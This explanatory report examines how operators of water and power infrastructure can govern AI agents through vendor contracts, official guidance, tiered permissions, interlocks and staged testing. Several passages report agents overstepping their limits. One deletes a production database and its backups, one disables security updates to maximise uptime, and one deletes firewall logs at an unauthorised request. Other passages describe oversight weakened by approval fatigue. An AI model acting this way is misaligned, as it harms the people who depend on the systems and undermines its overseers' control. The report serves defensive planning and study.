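These gaps matter most when something goes wrong. In May 2026, more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants stressed that incident responders need to see into the deployed system, know which vendor is responsible for what and have usable evidence. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies have begun to write instead of "AI" since NIST and others received an executive order to that effect in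 September.

### The Department of Homeland Security's division of duties

DHS published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* in November 2024. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as the first American AI framework specific to critical infrastructure. DHS wrote it with an advisory board that included the heads of technology and infrastructure companies.

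DHS sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI. It suggested duties for five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, operators, civil society (such as universities, unions and non-profits) and the public sector. The duties cover securing the computing environment, designing models responsibly, managing data, deploying systems safely and monitoring how they perform.

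Cloud providers should check the hardware and software they buy, manage weaknesses, test their systems and encrypt confidential data. Developers should test their models for bias, weaknesses and ways of failing, and support independent assessments of models that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure. Operators should maintain strong cybersecurity around their AI systems and be open with the public about how they use AI to provide a service.

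None of the five groups is specifically for vendors. A firm that builds a pump agent on someone else's model might count as a developer, but it can't independently assess the model the way its maker can. The vendor also makes many of the decisions that matter to the utility, such as which version to use and what to tell the model about the tank. A utility that used the five groups to write its contracts would have to add the vendor's duties itself.

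The framework never had legal force. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported that, when DHS released the framework, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas left companies to decide whether to adopt its duties. It was also one of the policies built around the Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* still listed the framework two months later. It is unclear whether DHS has since withdrawn it or whether many companies use it. An operator can still copy its duties into a contract, where they would bind whoever signed.

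### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

NIST is working on a more practical aid for operators, a profile that applies its AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. The framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, sets out the characteristics of trustworthy AI for organisations of every kind. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note, announced plans for the profile on 7 April 2026. According to the note, the profile will direct operators to suitable risk management practices, then help them state their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain "in an actionable way".

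Sheh and Stanley mention requirements such as explainable decisions and graceful degradation, meaning that a system loses abilities gradually and safely instead of failing all at once. The utility would have to turn "graceful degradation" into a testable requirement before a vendor could use it. For the pump agent, the utility might write, "If the demand forecast stops arriving, keep yesterday's schedule and alert the duty engineer within one minute." Once the vendor has built this, the utility can test it by disconnecting the forecast feed.

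Another requirement on their list, deterministic behaviour, is harder to apply to agents, because a language model may answer the same request differently each time. The profile can't be meant to apply this requirement strictly, since that would exclude most agents from critical infrastructure, and the note's examples include agents that respond to cyber incidents on their own. The note also pairs autonomous robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers, which suggests that the limits around an agent must be deterministic even if its choices vary.

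NIST does not appear to have issued a draft of the profile since April. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page listed only the concept note in June, and its AI programme page, updated on 30 September, mentions no draft. NIST is also revising the underlying framework, so the profile may have to change too. Operators that want to influence the text can join the mailing list and discussion group described in NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*.

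A separate NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity has reached a preliminary draft, but in May NIST (2026) was still consulting on whether and how to include roles in it. NIST was also asking how to adapt bills of materials to AI. These are the lists of components that suppliers provide with a product, and a good one would at least list the model inside a utility's pump agent.

### What vendors promise in public

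An operator choosing between vendors can compare the public commitments each has already made. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method for judging what companies that supply AI agents add to society's ability to withstand the agents' failures. It adapts a framework that other researchers designed for countries and tested on Australia. Most of its 16 indicators come from an expert list of priority measures for managing the risks of agents.

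| Capacity | What a company can affect | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | How exposed society is to failures of its agents | Reach of its agents; how much they may do without approval; whether it presents them as workers; limits on their use |
| Coping | How well users can respond to a failure | Means of halting an agent; logs; sending risky decisions to people; repairing or compensating for errors |
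| Adaptive | How well others can prevent or learn from failures | Verifiable identity and limited permissions for each agent; public incident reports; rewards for finding flaws; risk thresholds; capability tests; simulated attacks by outsiders |
| Transformative | Lasting changes that favour defenders and customers | AI tools that strengthen others' defences; tools that let customers control their agents |

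The researchers tried the method on Microsoft. They searched 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and assigned 142 of them to the indicators. Microsoft's commitments were strongest in areas that also helped sell its products, such as identity controls and security tools. They were weaker on emergency shutdown, firm limits on its agents' capabilities, public reporting of incidents and remedies for people harmed by errors. Its guidance also tended to make customers responsible for using the agents safely.

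Counting keywords alone would have led to a different conclusion. Risk thresholds had the most matching passages of any indicator (25), and repairing errors was in the top four with 15. A company can evidently write a lot about a subject without committing to much, so a utility reading a vendor's policies should look for what the vendor must do and by when.

Simons and colleagues do not treat the result as a score for Microsoft. They looked at one company and only at what it had published, so Microsoft may have measures it has not disclosed, and those it has published may not work. Nobody has yet checked whether independent reviewers would classify the passages in the same way, or whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer incidents. For now, the indicators are more useful as questions for vendors. Those on halting an agent, repairing its errors and disclosing incidents are good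 starting points, since the trial found public promises on these points weak and a contract can replace them with binding commitments.

### What to put in the contract

Banks have some of the most detailed advice on such contracts. The OCC (2026), the federal agency that supervises American national banks, issued a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. The framework creates no new duties, but the OCC suggests that controls should increase with the consequences of a failure, however simple or advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Similarly, a utility needs much stronger contract terms for an agent that controls pumps than for one that drafts its newsletter.

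National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends that banks consider an AI addendum to their vendor contracts. The addendum would cover approved uses, changes to the AI, incident reports, audits, data use and liability, among other things. The table adapts this advice to the pump agent and adds terms that a plant needs because it can't simply stop running. The time periods in the table are examples.

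| Term | What the vendor agrees to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | Name the exact model version, and give 60 days' notice of a new one with a description of the differences | The agent may behave differently although the product looks the same |
| Right to refuse or delay an update | Keep the old version running for six months after the notice, and let the utility choose the date of the change | The utility needs time to test the new version and a safe moment to install it |
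| Test evidence | Provide results, including failures, from tasks like the utility's, and repeat the tests for every new version | General test scores reveal little about pump schedules, and old results may not apply to a new model |
| Logs | Record the data the agent received, the model version, each action and each human approval, and give the utility its own copy | Without these records, nobody can tell a bad model from a bad sensor |
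| Incident notice | Report an incident within four hours, including one at another customer or a supplier | The utility may have only 12 or 24 hours to warn the authorities, and the same fault may be about to affect it |
| Support during an outage | Have an engineer available day and night who can restore the last working version, whoever caused the fault | Otherwise each supplier may wait for another to act while customers have no water |
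| Data use | Train no model on the utility's data without written consent, list who can read it, and delete it on request | Plant layouts and alarm records would help an attacker |
| Exit | Hand over settings and records in a usable format, help with the transition, and close all the vendor's accounts | The vendor may go out of business, and a forgotten login gives intruders a way in |

The contract also has to define the agent's job. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) advises banks to write limits that they can test, including the exact point at which the agent must stop and ask a person. For a utility, "never plan for a tank level below 30%" is testable, while "manage the tank responsibly" is not. Equipment outside the agent should also enforce the limit. Mayer Brown also advises putting any extension of the agent's access or autonomy through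 a formal change procedure. Otherwise, a vendor can add abilities to an existing product, and the utility might then have an agent with powers that nobody there approved.

The right to refuse an update is the hardest of these terms to obtain. Keeping an old model running costs the developer money, and an operator that refuses every update may refuse a fix for a serious security weakness. The vendor also can't promise the utility six months if the developer has promised the vendor only three, so before signing, the utility should ask the vendor what the developer has promised. A realistic term would let the utility delay ordinary updates and set a shorter procedure for urgent fixes. If the developer retires the old model before the utility accepts the new one, the utility could switch the agent off and leave the contract without a penalty.

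A town utility may have little chance of negotiating any of this with a large vendor. Standard wording would help because many small operators could then ask for the same terms. NIST's profile could supply some of that wording.

### When a model update interrupts the water supply

Suppose the utility's tank holds 2,000 cubic metres. Between 6:00 and 10:00, customers use 300 cubic metres an hour more than the pumps can deliver, so the tank supplies the other 1,200. The vendor has instructed the model in writing to keep the tank at 30% or above. Every night for a year, the agent fills the tank to 90%, and the level falls to 30% by 10:00.

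Then the developer updates the model. The new version treats the 30% as an average for the day and saves electricity by filling the tank to only 50%. The low-level alarm sounds at 8:00, when the tank is down to 20%. The pumps are already running at full capacity, so staff can do little. The tank is empty by 9:20, and homes on high ground lose water.

Most of the blame belongs to the vendor. It let its product switch to the newest model automatically and did not repeat its tests. One night's trial of the new version would have shown a tank at 50% in the morning. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that testing a system once may not be enough if a model update can later change its behaviour. The vendor also relied on a sentence that a model could misread to set an essential limit.

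The developer's share of the blame depends on what it told the vendor. It could not have tested every customer's instructions, and it had never seen this one. If it announced the update in good time and kept the old version available, it is hard to fault. If it replaced the model without notice, or knew that the new version followed numerical limits less reliably and didn't say so, it shares the responsibility. The cloud provider ran the version it was told to run, and would be at fault only if it had moved the vendor to the new version on its own initiative or lost the records.

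The utility made mistakes too. Its alarm sounded too late to refill the tank, and nobody checked the level at 6:00. A small utility could fairly reply that it bought the agent because it had nobody to watch the tank at night. But the utility was the only one of the four that knew how much water the town needs in the morning, and it could have cheaply added an alarm for any level below 80% at 6:00.

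A utility may have to pay for most of a loss even when the vendor is at fault. Suppose the interruption costs the utility $400,000 in emergency supplies, repairs and compensation, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fee of $60,000. Even if the vendor admits full responsibility, the utility is left with the other $340,000. It has no contract with the developer, so to recover money from it, the utility would have to rely on general negligence or product liability law. Whether that law covers this kind of financial loss varies by country. The vendor may have its own claim against the developer, but only if the developer's terms included a commitment about how the model would behave after an update.

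The guidance described so far doesn't determine who compensates whom. DHS and NIST offer voluntary advice on reducing risk. The OCC's framework addresses contractual responsibility for a model's errors, as National Law Review reports, but leaves the bank and its vendor to decide who is responsible. The utility also has to prove what happened. If its logs don't record the model version, it may be unable to show that anything changed that night.

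A contract could deal with much of this by removing the limit on liability when the vendor changes the model without notice. Vendors will object that they could then owe large sums over a trivial deviation. For higher-risk uses, Mayer Brown suggests a compromise in which the vendor pays only for serious breaches of the agent's limits but must still report every action outside the agent's authority. Under such a clause, the utility would have heard about the first plan that let the tank fall below 30%, even if no home had lost water that day. A vendor may want a higher fee for accepting unlimited liability, or may refuse because the developer won't give it the same promise. If it refuses, the utility at least learns before signing that nobody has promised to keep the model stable.

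## How should an operator decide what an agent may do?

A contract can commit a vendor to an agent's limits, but the operator has to choose those limits first. Two non-binding official guides offer advice. CISA and eight partner agencies published one on AI in OT in December 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partners, including CISA, published one on agents in May 2026. Both recommend caution and thorough testing, but neither specifies how good an agent's record has to be before the operator gives it more authority.

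### What the two guides recommend

CISA's OT guide has four principles:

1. Understand AI. Staff learn how it can fail, and the operator agrees with its suppliers who is responsible for what.
2. Consider whether to use AI in OT at all. The operator weighs the benefits against simpler technology and decides which plant data may leave the site.
3. Establish governance and assurance. Senior leaders, plant engineers and security staff set the rules, and the system goes through tests away from the live plant.
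4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices (the guide's summary calls them "safety and security practices"). Staff monitor the system and can return to ordinary automation or manual control.

The second principle is easy to skip when a vendor is offering a demonstration. The guide's example is a fictional operator that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator decides beforehand that the system should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, that false alarms must be rare, and that data collection may use at most 80% of the network's capacity. Writing down such figures first gives an operator a reason to reject a product that misses them.

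The guide's Purdue mapping puts language models and agents in the business networks (levels 4 and 5), but it describes typical use and doesn't rule out other uses. The guide also favors designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent inbound access. For example, a waterworks could send its tank readings to an office server through a one-way device. An agent on that server could draft a pump schedule, but it couldn't send a command back through the link.

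The guide says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can invent plausible answers. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

The Australian Signals Directorate's agent guide is stricter about which tasks agents may do. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests abolishing a pointless process instead of automating it. The guide sorts the risks into five categories, and the table adds a comparable failure at a waterworks for each.

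| Risk | Example in the guide | Similar failure at a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's excessive access to approve payments | A maintenance agent can also change pump settings, and an attacker uses that access |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up | An agent keeps its access to a pump after the job has ended |
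| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots | An agent told to save electricity lets the tank run low |
| Structural | Linked agents pass on invented information, which other agents accept as true | A false demand forecast goes from one agent to another and into the pump schedule |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and scattered logs hide which one made the error | Nobody can tell which agent cancelled a repair |

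An appendix lists measures an organisation should have in place before it introduces any agent. They include strong authentication, encryption, an isolated environment for the system, login credentials that expire when a job ends, checks on suppliers, and an incident plan that staff regularly test. Almost all of these are ordinary cybersecurity measures, and a utility that lacks them, such as one whose staff share a password, isn't ready for even a good agent.

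Under one item on the list, owners should include only components they fully understand. This is impossible to follow literally, because nobody fully understands how a large language model arrives at its answers. But the item also refers to the effects and processes that a component may trigger, which suggests a workable version in which the operator should know everything the agent can reach and set in motion.

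The guide also limits agents to low-risk tasks, but recommends that high-stakes actions require both human approval and the agreement of several agents. The most likely explanation is that the agencies expect some organisations to go further than advised and see the limit as provisional. They are cautious because security practices, tests and standards are still immature, and all of these may improve.

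### A ladder of authority

The agent guide recommends giving an agent more autonomy in phases and withdrawing it after failures, but doesn't define the phases. In 2020 the VDE, a German engineering association, described six levels for grid operation, from manual control to full automation. The ladder below has four steps, which correspond to permissions an operator can set in its systems. The evidence in the third column is a proposal that builds on both guides.

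| Step | What the agent may do with the pumps | Evidence that justifies it | What forces a step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Study tank levels and electricity prices | The basic security measures are in place, and the operator knows who can see the data | The agent reads or sends data outside its task |
| Recommend | Propose tonight's schedule, which staff enter themselves | Its proposals on past data were useful, and staff can check them against another source | False alarms multiply, or staff can no longer verify the advice |
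| Act after approval | Send the schedule to the pumps once an engineer agrees | Staff would have accepted its proposals over many weeks, including unusual days, and interlocks block the worst commands | Staff approve without checking, or the agent acts without approval |
| Act within fixed limits | Change the schedule alone while the tank stays within set levels | Its approved actions caused no serious error, and staff or a device can correct a mistake before it does harm | The agent breaches a limit, a sensor fails, the model changes, or nobody is available to respond |

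Many agents could stay at the second step permanently. An operator that gets good advice from an agent may gain little by letting it act.

The operator should also place each action on the ladder separately, because one agent may do several jobs. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten* describes two German systems whose departments and labels are a poor guide to what they can do. At a company that runs a local grid, a planning tool requests missing documents and writes information into the planning records. An agent for grid control rooms, built by the Fraunhofer research organisation, has only read data in its trials, although a control room sounds like a more dangerous place for an agent.

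To justify letting an agent make recommendations, an operator needs to know how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses real faults. CISA advises comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. When faults are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 pump readings a week, one of which shows a real fault. If the agent catches that fault but also raises an alarm on 2% of the healthy readings, staff receive about 20 false alarms for every real one and may soon ignore them all.

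A named person should approve each increase in an agent's authority, but reductions can be automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. A change of model should also trigger restrictions until the operator has repeated its tests.

Operators should also consider near-misses when deciding what an agent may do. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaches its controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the examples include moving physical equipment without authorisation. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. They exclude actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions,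 since the agent was then following instructions. That distinction is useful to investigators, but an operator should reduce the agent's authority in both cases because the equipment is equally at risk.

Real projects are mostly on the lower steps. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, describes early industrial agents that monitor equipment and leave decisions to staff. An agent might find that a machine's failures depend on how often it runs, not on its age, and recommend a different maintenance schedule. At the American utility Duke Energy, agents prepare data for studies of new grid connections, conventional software runs the simulations, and engineers make the final decisions. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, Amazon Web Services, which sells the agents, says they cut about two weeks of preparation to hours. They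 do this without any control over the live grid.

Vendors are already aiming for higher steps of the ladder. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced industrial agents that would "recommend or initiate" corrective actions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. The companies said staff would keep control of critical decisions. But "recommend or initiate" covers three steps of the ladder, so a buyer would need to know which actions the product can start, whether it asks first, and whether the buyer can turn that ability off.

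### Permissions, identities and interlocks

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access that its task requires. An agent that proposes pump schedules needs to read tank levels, demand forecasts and electricity prices, and to write to one list of proposals. It doesn't need to delete old readings, change alarm settings or see the chlorine controls.

In May 2026, an agent without such limits deleted a live database and its backups at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into credentials that didn't match. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that, according to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking. It didn't need to be malicious or especially clever to do this damage. Keeping the backups under a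 separate account that the agent couldn't use would have preserved them.

Broad permissions can also let people use an agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives an agent wide access so that it can install updates. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install a security fix and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the employee had no right to do so. To prevent this, the system has to check who is asking and what they may do on every request, because someone's rights may have changed since the agent started.

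Each agent also needs its own identity. If a pump agent stops the pumps using the duty engineer's login, the records will show that the engineer stopped them, and cutting off the agent will lock out the engineer in the middle of an incident. A separate identity lets the operator trace the agent's actions and withdraw only the agent's access. The agent guide recommends keeping a register of approved agents and having systems refuse any agent that isn't on it.

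MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that in October 2026 the NSA advised operators to continuously verify every user, device and communication, but conceded that older plant equipment may not support this. A controller without passwords can't distinguish an agent from an engineer. The operator could place a newer device in front of it that recognises the sender and passes on only a short list of commands, such as "start pump 2". If that isn't possible, the agent shouldn't be connected to the controller.

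Permissions determine which commands an agent can send. They don't prevent it from sending a permitted command at the wrong time, so the operator also needs interlocks. A float switch in a water tank, wired directly to the pump starter, can start the pumps at a low level whatever the agent commands. Sharma and Pursiainen point to international guidance on functional safety that also puts non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

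An interlock works only if it is independent of the agent. If software replaces the float switch but uses the same level sensor as the agent, and that sensor sticks at "full", both will leave the pumps off. The agent also must not be able to change the level at which the switch operates. Interlocks can create hazards too. An automatic restart could injure a crew repairing the pump, so the crew has to disconnect the pump's power first.

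### A worked example with a water tank

In this invented example, a full tank holds 1,200 cubic metres, and the utility must keep at least 600 for firefighting. An agent controlling the pumps wrongly stops them when the tank is full. The tank then loses 150 cubic metres an hour, so it reaches the 600 minimum in 4 hours. An alarm set at 1,000 cubic metres sounds after 80 minutes, which leaves 160 minutes to respond.

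Whether that is enough depends on how quickly staff can respond. Thapa and colleagues argue that for infrastructure, the useful measure is the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it. That includes confirming the alarm, deciding what to do, doing it and checking that it worked. If staff need 30 minutes for all this once the alarm sounds, and the restarted pumps can refill the tank faster than the town empties it, they have 130 minutes to spare.

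Suppose the agent also controls the chlorine and sets a harmful dose. The water reaches the first customers in 20 minutes, but staff again need 30 minutes to respond.

| | Pumps wrongly stopped | Chlorine wrongly dosed |
|---|---|---|
| Time from error to harm | 240 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time from error to alarm | 80 minutes | 0 minutes at best |
| Time left for staff | 160 minutes | 20 minutes at best |
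| Time staff need | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Margin | 130 minutes | 10 minutes too late |

The pumps are a reasonable candidate for the top step of the ladder, with a float switch as a second defence. A switch set to restart the pumps at 700 cubic metres would act after 200 minutes, 40 minutes before the limit, even if nobody hears the alarm.

No alarm is early enough for the chlorine dosing. The plant should have an independent device that can stop the dosing pump or hold the dose within a safe range, whether or not it uses AI. The agent should only read the measurements or, at most, recommend that someone look at them. An opinion article in CyberScoop also warns that a model could misread a faulty sensor and cause a change in chemical dosing, with immediate physical effects even though the security controls are intact.

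The margin for the pumps can also shrink. If hot weather doubles the loss to 300 cubic metres an hour, staff have 80 minutes after the alarm instead of 160. If the tank also starts at 800 cubic metres, it reaches the limit in 40 minutes, leaving staff 10 minutes to spare. In that case, if the only engineer on call at night needs an hour to get there, they will arrive too late.

The utility can set a rule that the agent hands over control at a level no lower than the reserve plus the fastest expected loss multiplied by the response time. With a reserve of 600 cubic metres, a loss of 300 cubic metres an hour and a one-hour response, the minimum is 900 cubic metres. By day, with a half-hour response, it is 750. A small utility may want an agent mainly for the night, when nobody is watching, but it has to set the tightest limits then because mistakes take longest to correct.

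### Is approval by a busy operator a formality?

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling computer files and found that problems with user review had played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give users the information they needed, for instance because it showed a command without its effect on their files. Some reports belong to both groups.

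These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report cases where it prevented damage. The users also weren't control-room staff with formal procedures. But many stopped checking even though they had an interest in protecting their own files.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains part of the reason. Users have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, and what it might lead to. After many requests, people stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers can lose their independent understanding of a task long before any failure reveals it. A clean record of approvals may therefore mean either that the agent is reliable or that nobody is checking its work.

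According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told the US government that approval fatigue was a core weakness, and Microsoft argued for asking people to review only uncertain or higher-impact actions. All three companies sell agents and would benefit from fewer interruptions, but the reports of lost files support their claims. Google DeepMind also expects attackers to exploit tired reviewers, for example with summaries that make a harmful action look harmless.

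The number of approval requests affects whether an engineer has time to check each one properly. An agent that asks for approval every 3 minutes makes 160 requests in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check takes 2 minutes, the engineer spends 320 minutes checking requests, which leaves only a third of the shift for other work. If the agent asks only about the six most consequential changes, the checks take 12 minutes. Control rooms can often limit requests this way, because a waterworks needs far fewer important changes in a day than a programmer's agent makes to files.

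Operators can also improve the request itself. A tired engineer can judge "Stop pumps 1 and 3; the tank will fall to 640 by 06:00" more easily than "Stop pumps 1 and 3", especially next to a reading from a sensor that the agent doesn't use. Some agent platforms let the reviewer change a proposal instead of only accepting or rejecting it. A utility can occasionally include a proposal it knows to be wrong, with the pumps disconnected from the test, to find out whether anyone rejects it.

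Even good approval procedures will miss some errors, so the operator should ask what would happen if staff approved everything. In the tank example, a bad approval sets off an alarm and then trips a float switch, and the town keeps its reserve. In the chlorine example, a wrong dose could reach customers before anyone corrected it. Human approval is worth having in both cases, but the chlorine plant also needs an independent device that makes the wrong dose impossible. If it can't install one, human approval alone doesn't justify letting the agent act.

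### Does low-risk-only advice give up safety gains?

The opposite complaint is that people are too slow, and that keeping agents away from important tasks leaves operators less safe. Cyber defence is the best example. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against infrastructure organisations and government bodies faster and on a larger scale. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes John Harmon of the security company Elastic, whose research found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infecting a machine. Elastic sells products for this problem, and Harmon still wants people to oversee critical decisions. But if staff need 30 minutes to react, they will usually be too late, as in the chlorine example.

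In this case, the delay is a reason to let the agent act. A defensive agent that blocks a stolen account may keep an intruder out of the plant, and if it wrongly blocks an office worker's account, the worker loses some time until the IT desk restores access. Because the action is easy to reverse and does little harm when it is wrong, it arguably qualifies as low-risk even though the threat is serious. Control-room accounts should be an exception, because locking out an engineer during an emergency could leave the town without water.

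What an agent may do therefore depends largely on what "low-risk" refers to. The agent guide doesn't set a threshold, but it advises operators to classify each action by its likely impact, its probability and whether it can be reversed. An operator that applies this test to individual actions rather than whole departments can use agents for more than the general advice seems to allow. In an August 2026 notice after the gym-booking incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its low-risk advice and said that defenders could use AI for analysis, setting priorities and making decisions.

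Speed is a weaker argument in the physical plant. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, which no human could do, and accept full automation there if the system's design ensures its safety. But language models usually take seconds to respond, so an agent would also be too slow. Grids already use fixed automatic protection for such tasks. The example supports fast automation, which need not involve an agent.

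Operators can also get many of the benefits on the lower steps. A waterworks with nobody on duty at night would be safer with an agent that detected an unusual fall in the tank's water level and phoned the engineer, and the agent would need no control over the pumps. A simple level alarm might do nearly as well for much less money, which is why CISA wants operators to consider established technology first.

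An operator that never lets an agent act would miss some gains. The agent might learn to run a network of pumps more safely than tired staff do, and the operator would never find out. Operators have published little evidence on how large those gains would be. An operator can collect this evidence in shadow mode without risking the service, so anyone who wants to give the agent more authority should have to show that it is justified.

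### Where to keep agents out

The case for bounded autonomy is that both AI and people have weaknesses in a crisis. For this reason, Sharma and Pursiainen reject both full automation and designs that rely only on a human override. Thapa and colleagues propose limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do, and providing a way to undo its actions. These limits protect the plant even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or an attacker takes it over.

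Engineers can limit only what they have thought of. Suppose the utility lets its agent run the pumps freely while the tank holds between 900 and 1,200 cubic metres. The agent might switch a pump on and off 40 times an hour to follow small changes in the electricity price. The tank stays within its limits, but the motor overheats and fails. The utility can learn from this mistake and add a limit on the number of starts, but it may not have time to learn from a mistake with a chemical dose.

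It is better to exclude agents from some functions, including the safety systems that shut a plant down, interlock settings, chemical dosing, and the protection settings that determine when a faulty power line is disconnected. An agent at a grid company could still draft a switching plan for engineers to check, and one at a hospital could reorder medicines without having access to the pumps that deliver them to patients. No agent should be able to change its own permissions or delete its own logs, because either would undermine the other limits.

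An operator who excludes an agent loses out if the agent would have done the job better. But an engineer can confirm that an agent has no connection to the dosing controller much more easily than they can confirm that an agent with a connection will always use it safely.

The exclusion has to be enforced technically, not just written into the agent's instructions. National Law Review reports that the American practices from October advise organisations to design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a system's settings. A forgotten network route to the dosing controller is such a mistake. Manufacturers are also building AI into industrial devices, some of which need an internet connection to work, so the equipment itself is another way in. CISA recommends that operators require vendors to disclose these features and let operators switch them off.

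## How can an agent be tested before it touches a live system?

A utility that wants an agent to schedule its pumps can test the agent in five stages: replay of past data, simulation, a test bed with real controllers, shadow mode, and a limited trial at one site. Each stage is closer to the real plant than the last and usually costs more. CISA's guide to AI in OT gives a shorter version of this sequence, in which operators begin with quick, simple tests on dedicated test equipment, move on to realistic systems with real hardware, and only then test in the live plant.

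| Stage | What the agent works with | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded readings, in order | Misread data, invented readings, proposals that break a rule | Effects of the agent's own choices |
| Simulation | A computer model of the plant that responds to commands | Errors that build up over hours, bad reactions to staged faults | Anything the model leaves out, such as a worn valve |
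| Test bed | Real controllers attached to small-scale or simulated equipment | Commands that a device rejects or can't survive, delays | The plant's own mix of old devices, the habits of its staff |
| Shadow mode | Live readings, with no control | Trouble with missing data, odd days and lost connections | Effects of the agent's choices, how staff behave once it has control |
| Limited trial | A few real commands at one site | Effects on real equipment and on staff | Rare events, conditions at other sites |

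### Replay and simulation

Replaying past data through the agent costs little because the utility already has the records. Staff give the agent last year's tank levels, water demand and electricity prices in chronological order, hide all later data at each step, and record what it proposes. If the agent proposes stopping the pumps at 3:00 with the tank half empty, staff have found a fault without putting anyone at risk. They should include the worst days on record, since an ordinary month may not contain a burst main or a broken sensor.

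Replaying past records doesn't show how the system would have responded to the agent. Suppose staff left the pumps running at 3:00 and the agent would have stopped them. The recorded level at 3:30 still reflects what the staff did, so every half hour the agent starts again from the result of their decisions, and its mistakes never add up. A simulator calculates the level that would have followed from the agent's command.

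Simulating how a plant responds to an agent's actions can change the result of a test considerably. *PLCWorld* (2026) gives AI models 100 invented tasks in controlling machines and moving materials. The models write programs for an industrial controller, and a simulated plant responds each time the controller runs through its program. Many programs that had passed the usual earlier checks failed to complete the task or broke a safety rule when run with the simulated plant.

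A simulator can also be wrong. Before relying on one, the utility can enter the commands its staff gave last year and compare the simulated tank levels with the recorded ones. The scoring can be faulty too. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers 41 kinds of engineering task, recommends checking the task and its scoring whenever every agent fails, because this often points to a defective test.

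### How agents have performed in simulated grids and control rooms

Published results range from perfect to poor. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), several models fixed the problems in every simulated grid they received. But in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a repair agent's success rate fell from 61.5% on a test grid with 14 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect) to 46.2% with 30 buses and 23.1% with 57. The larger grids needed more steps than the agent's limit allowed, so a higher limit might have narrowed the gap. *PowerBench* (2026) similarly found that agents analyzing data did reasonably well with one device but struggled with several, often after retrieving the right evidence.

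An agent's test results depend heavily on the tools around the model. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a power grid in such a poor state that the standard power-flow calculation had no solution. The models had to adjust generators, transformers and other equipment until a solution existed. On 46 cases from an 89-bus grid, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.6% and Claude Opus 5 solved 47.8% when they had to propose all their steps at once. Both solved every case when they could try each step in a simulator first. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 63.0% of cases with the same tools but only 15.2% when three copies of it shared the work, largely because it failed to submit its answers in the required form.

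A perfect score on this test doesn't mean the models are ready for a control room. The researchers ran each combination once and selected only cases they knew could be solved in ten steps or fewer. An agent on a real grid must also recognise when it can't solve the problem. A case could also count as solved when some voltages were outside their normal range, which the researchers measured separately.

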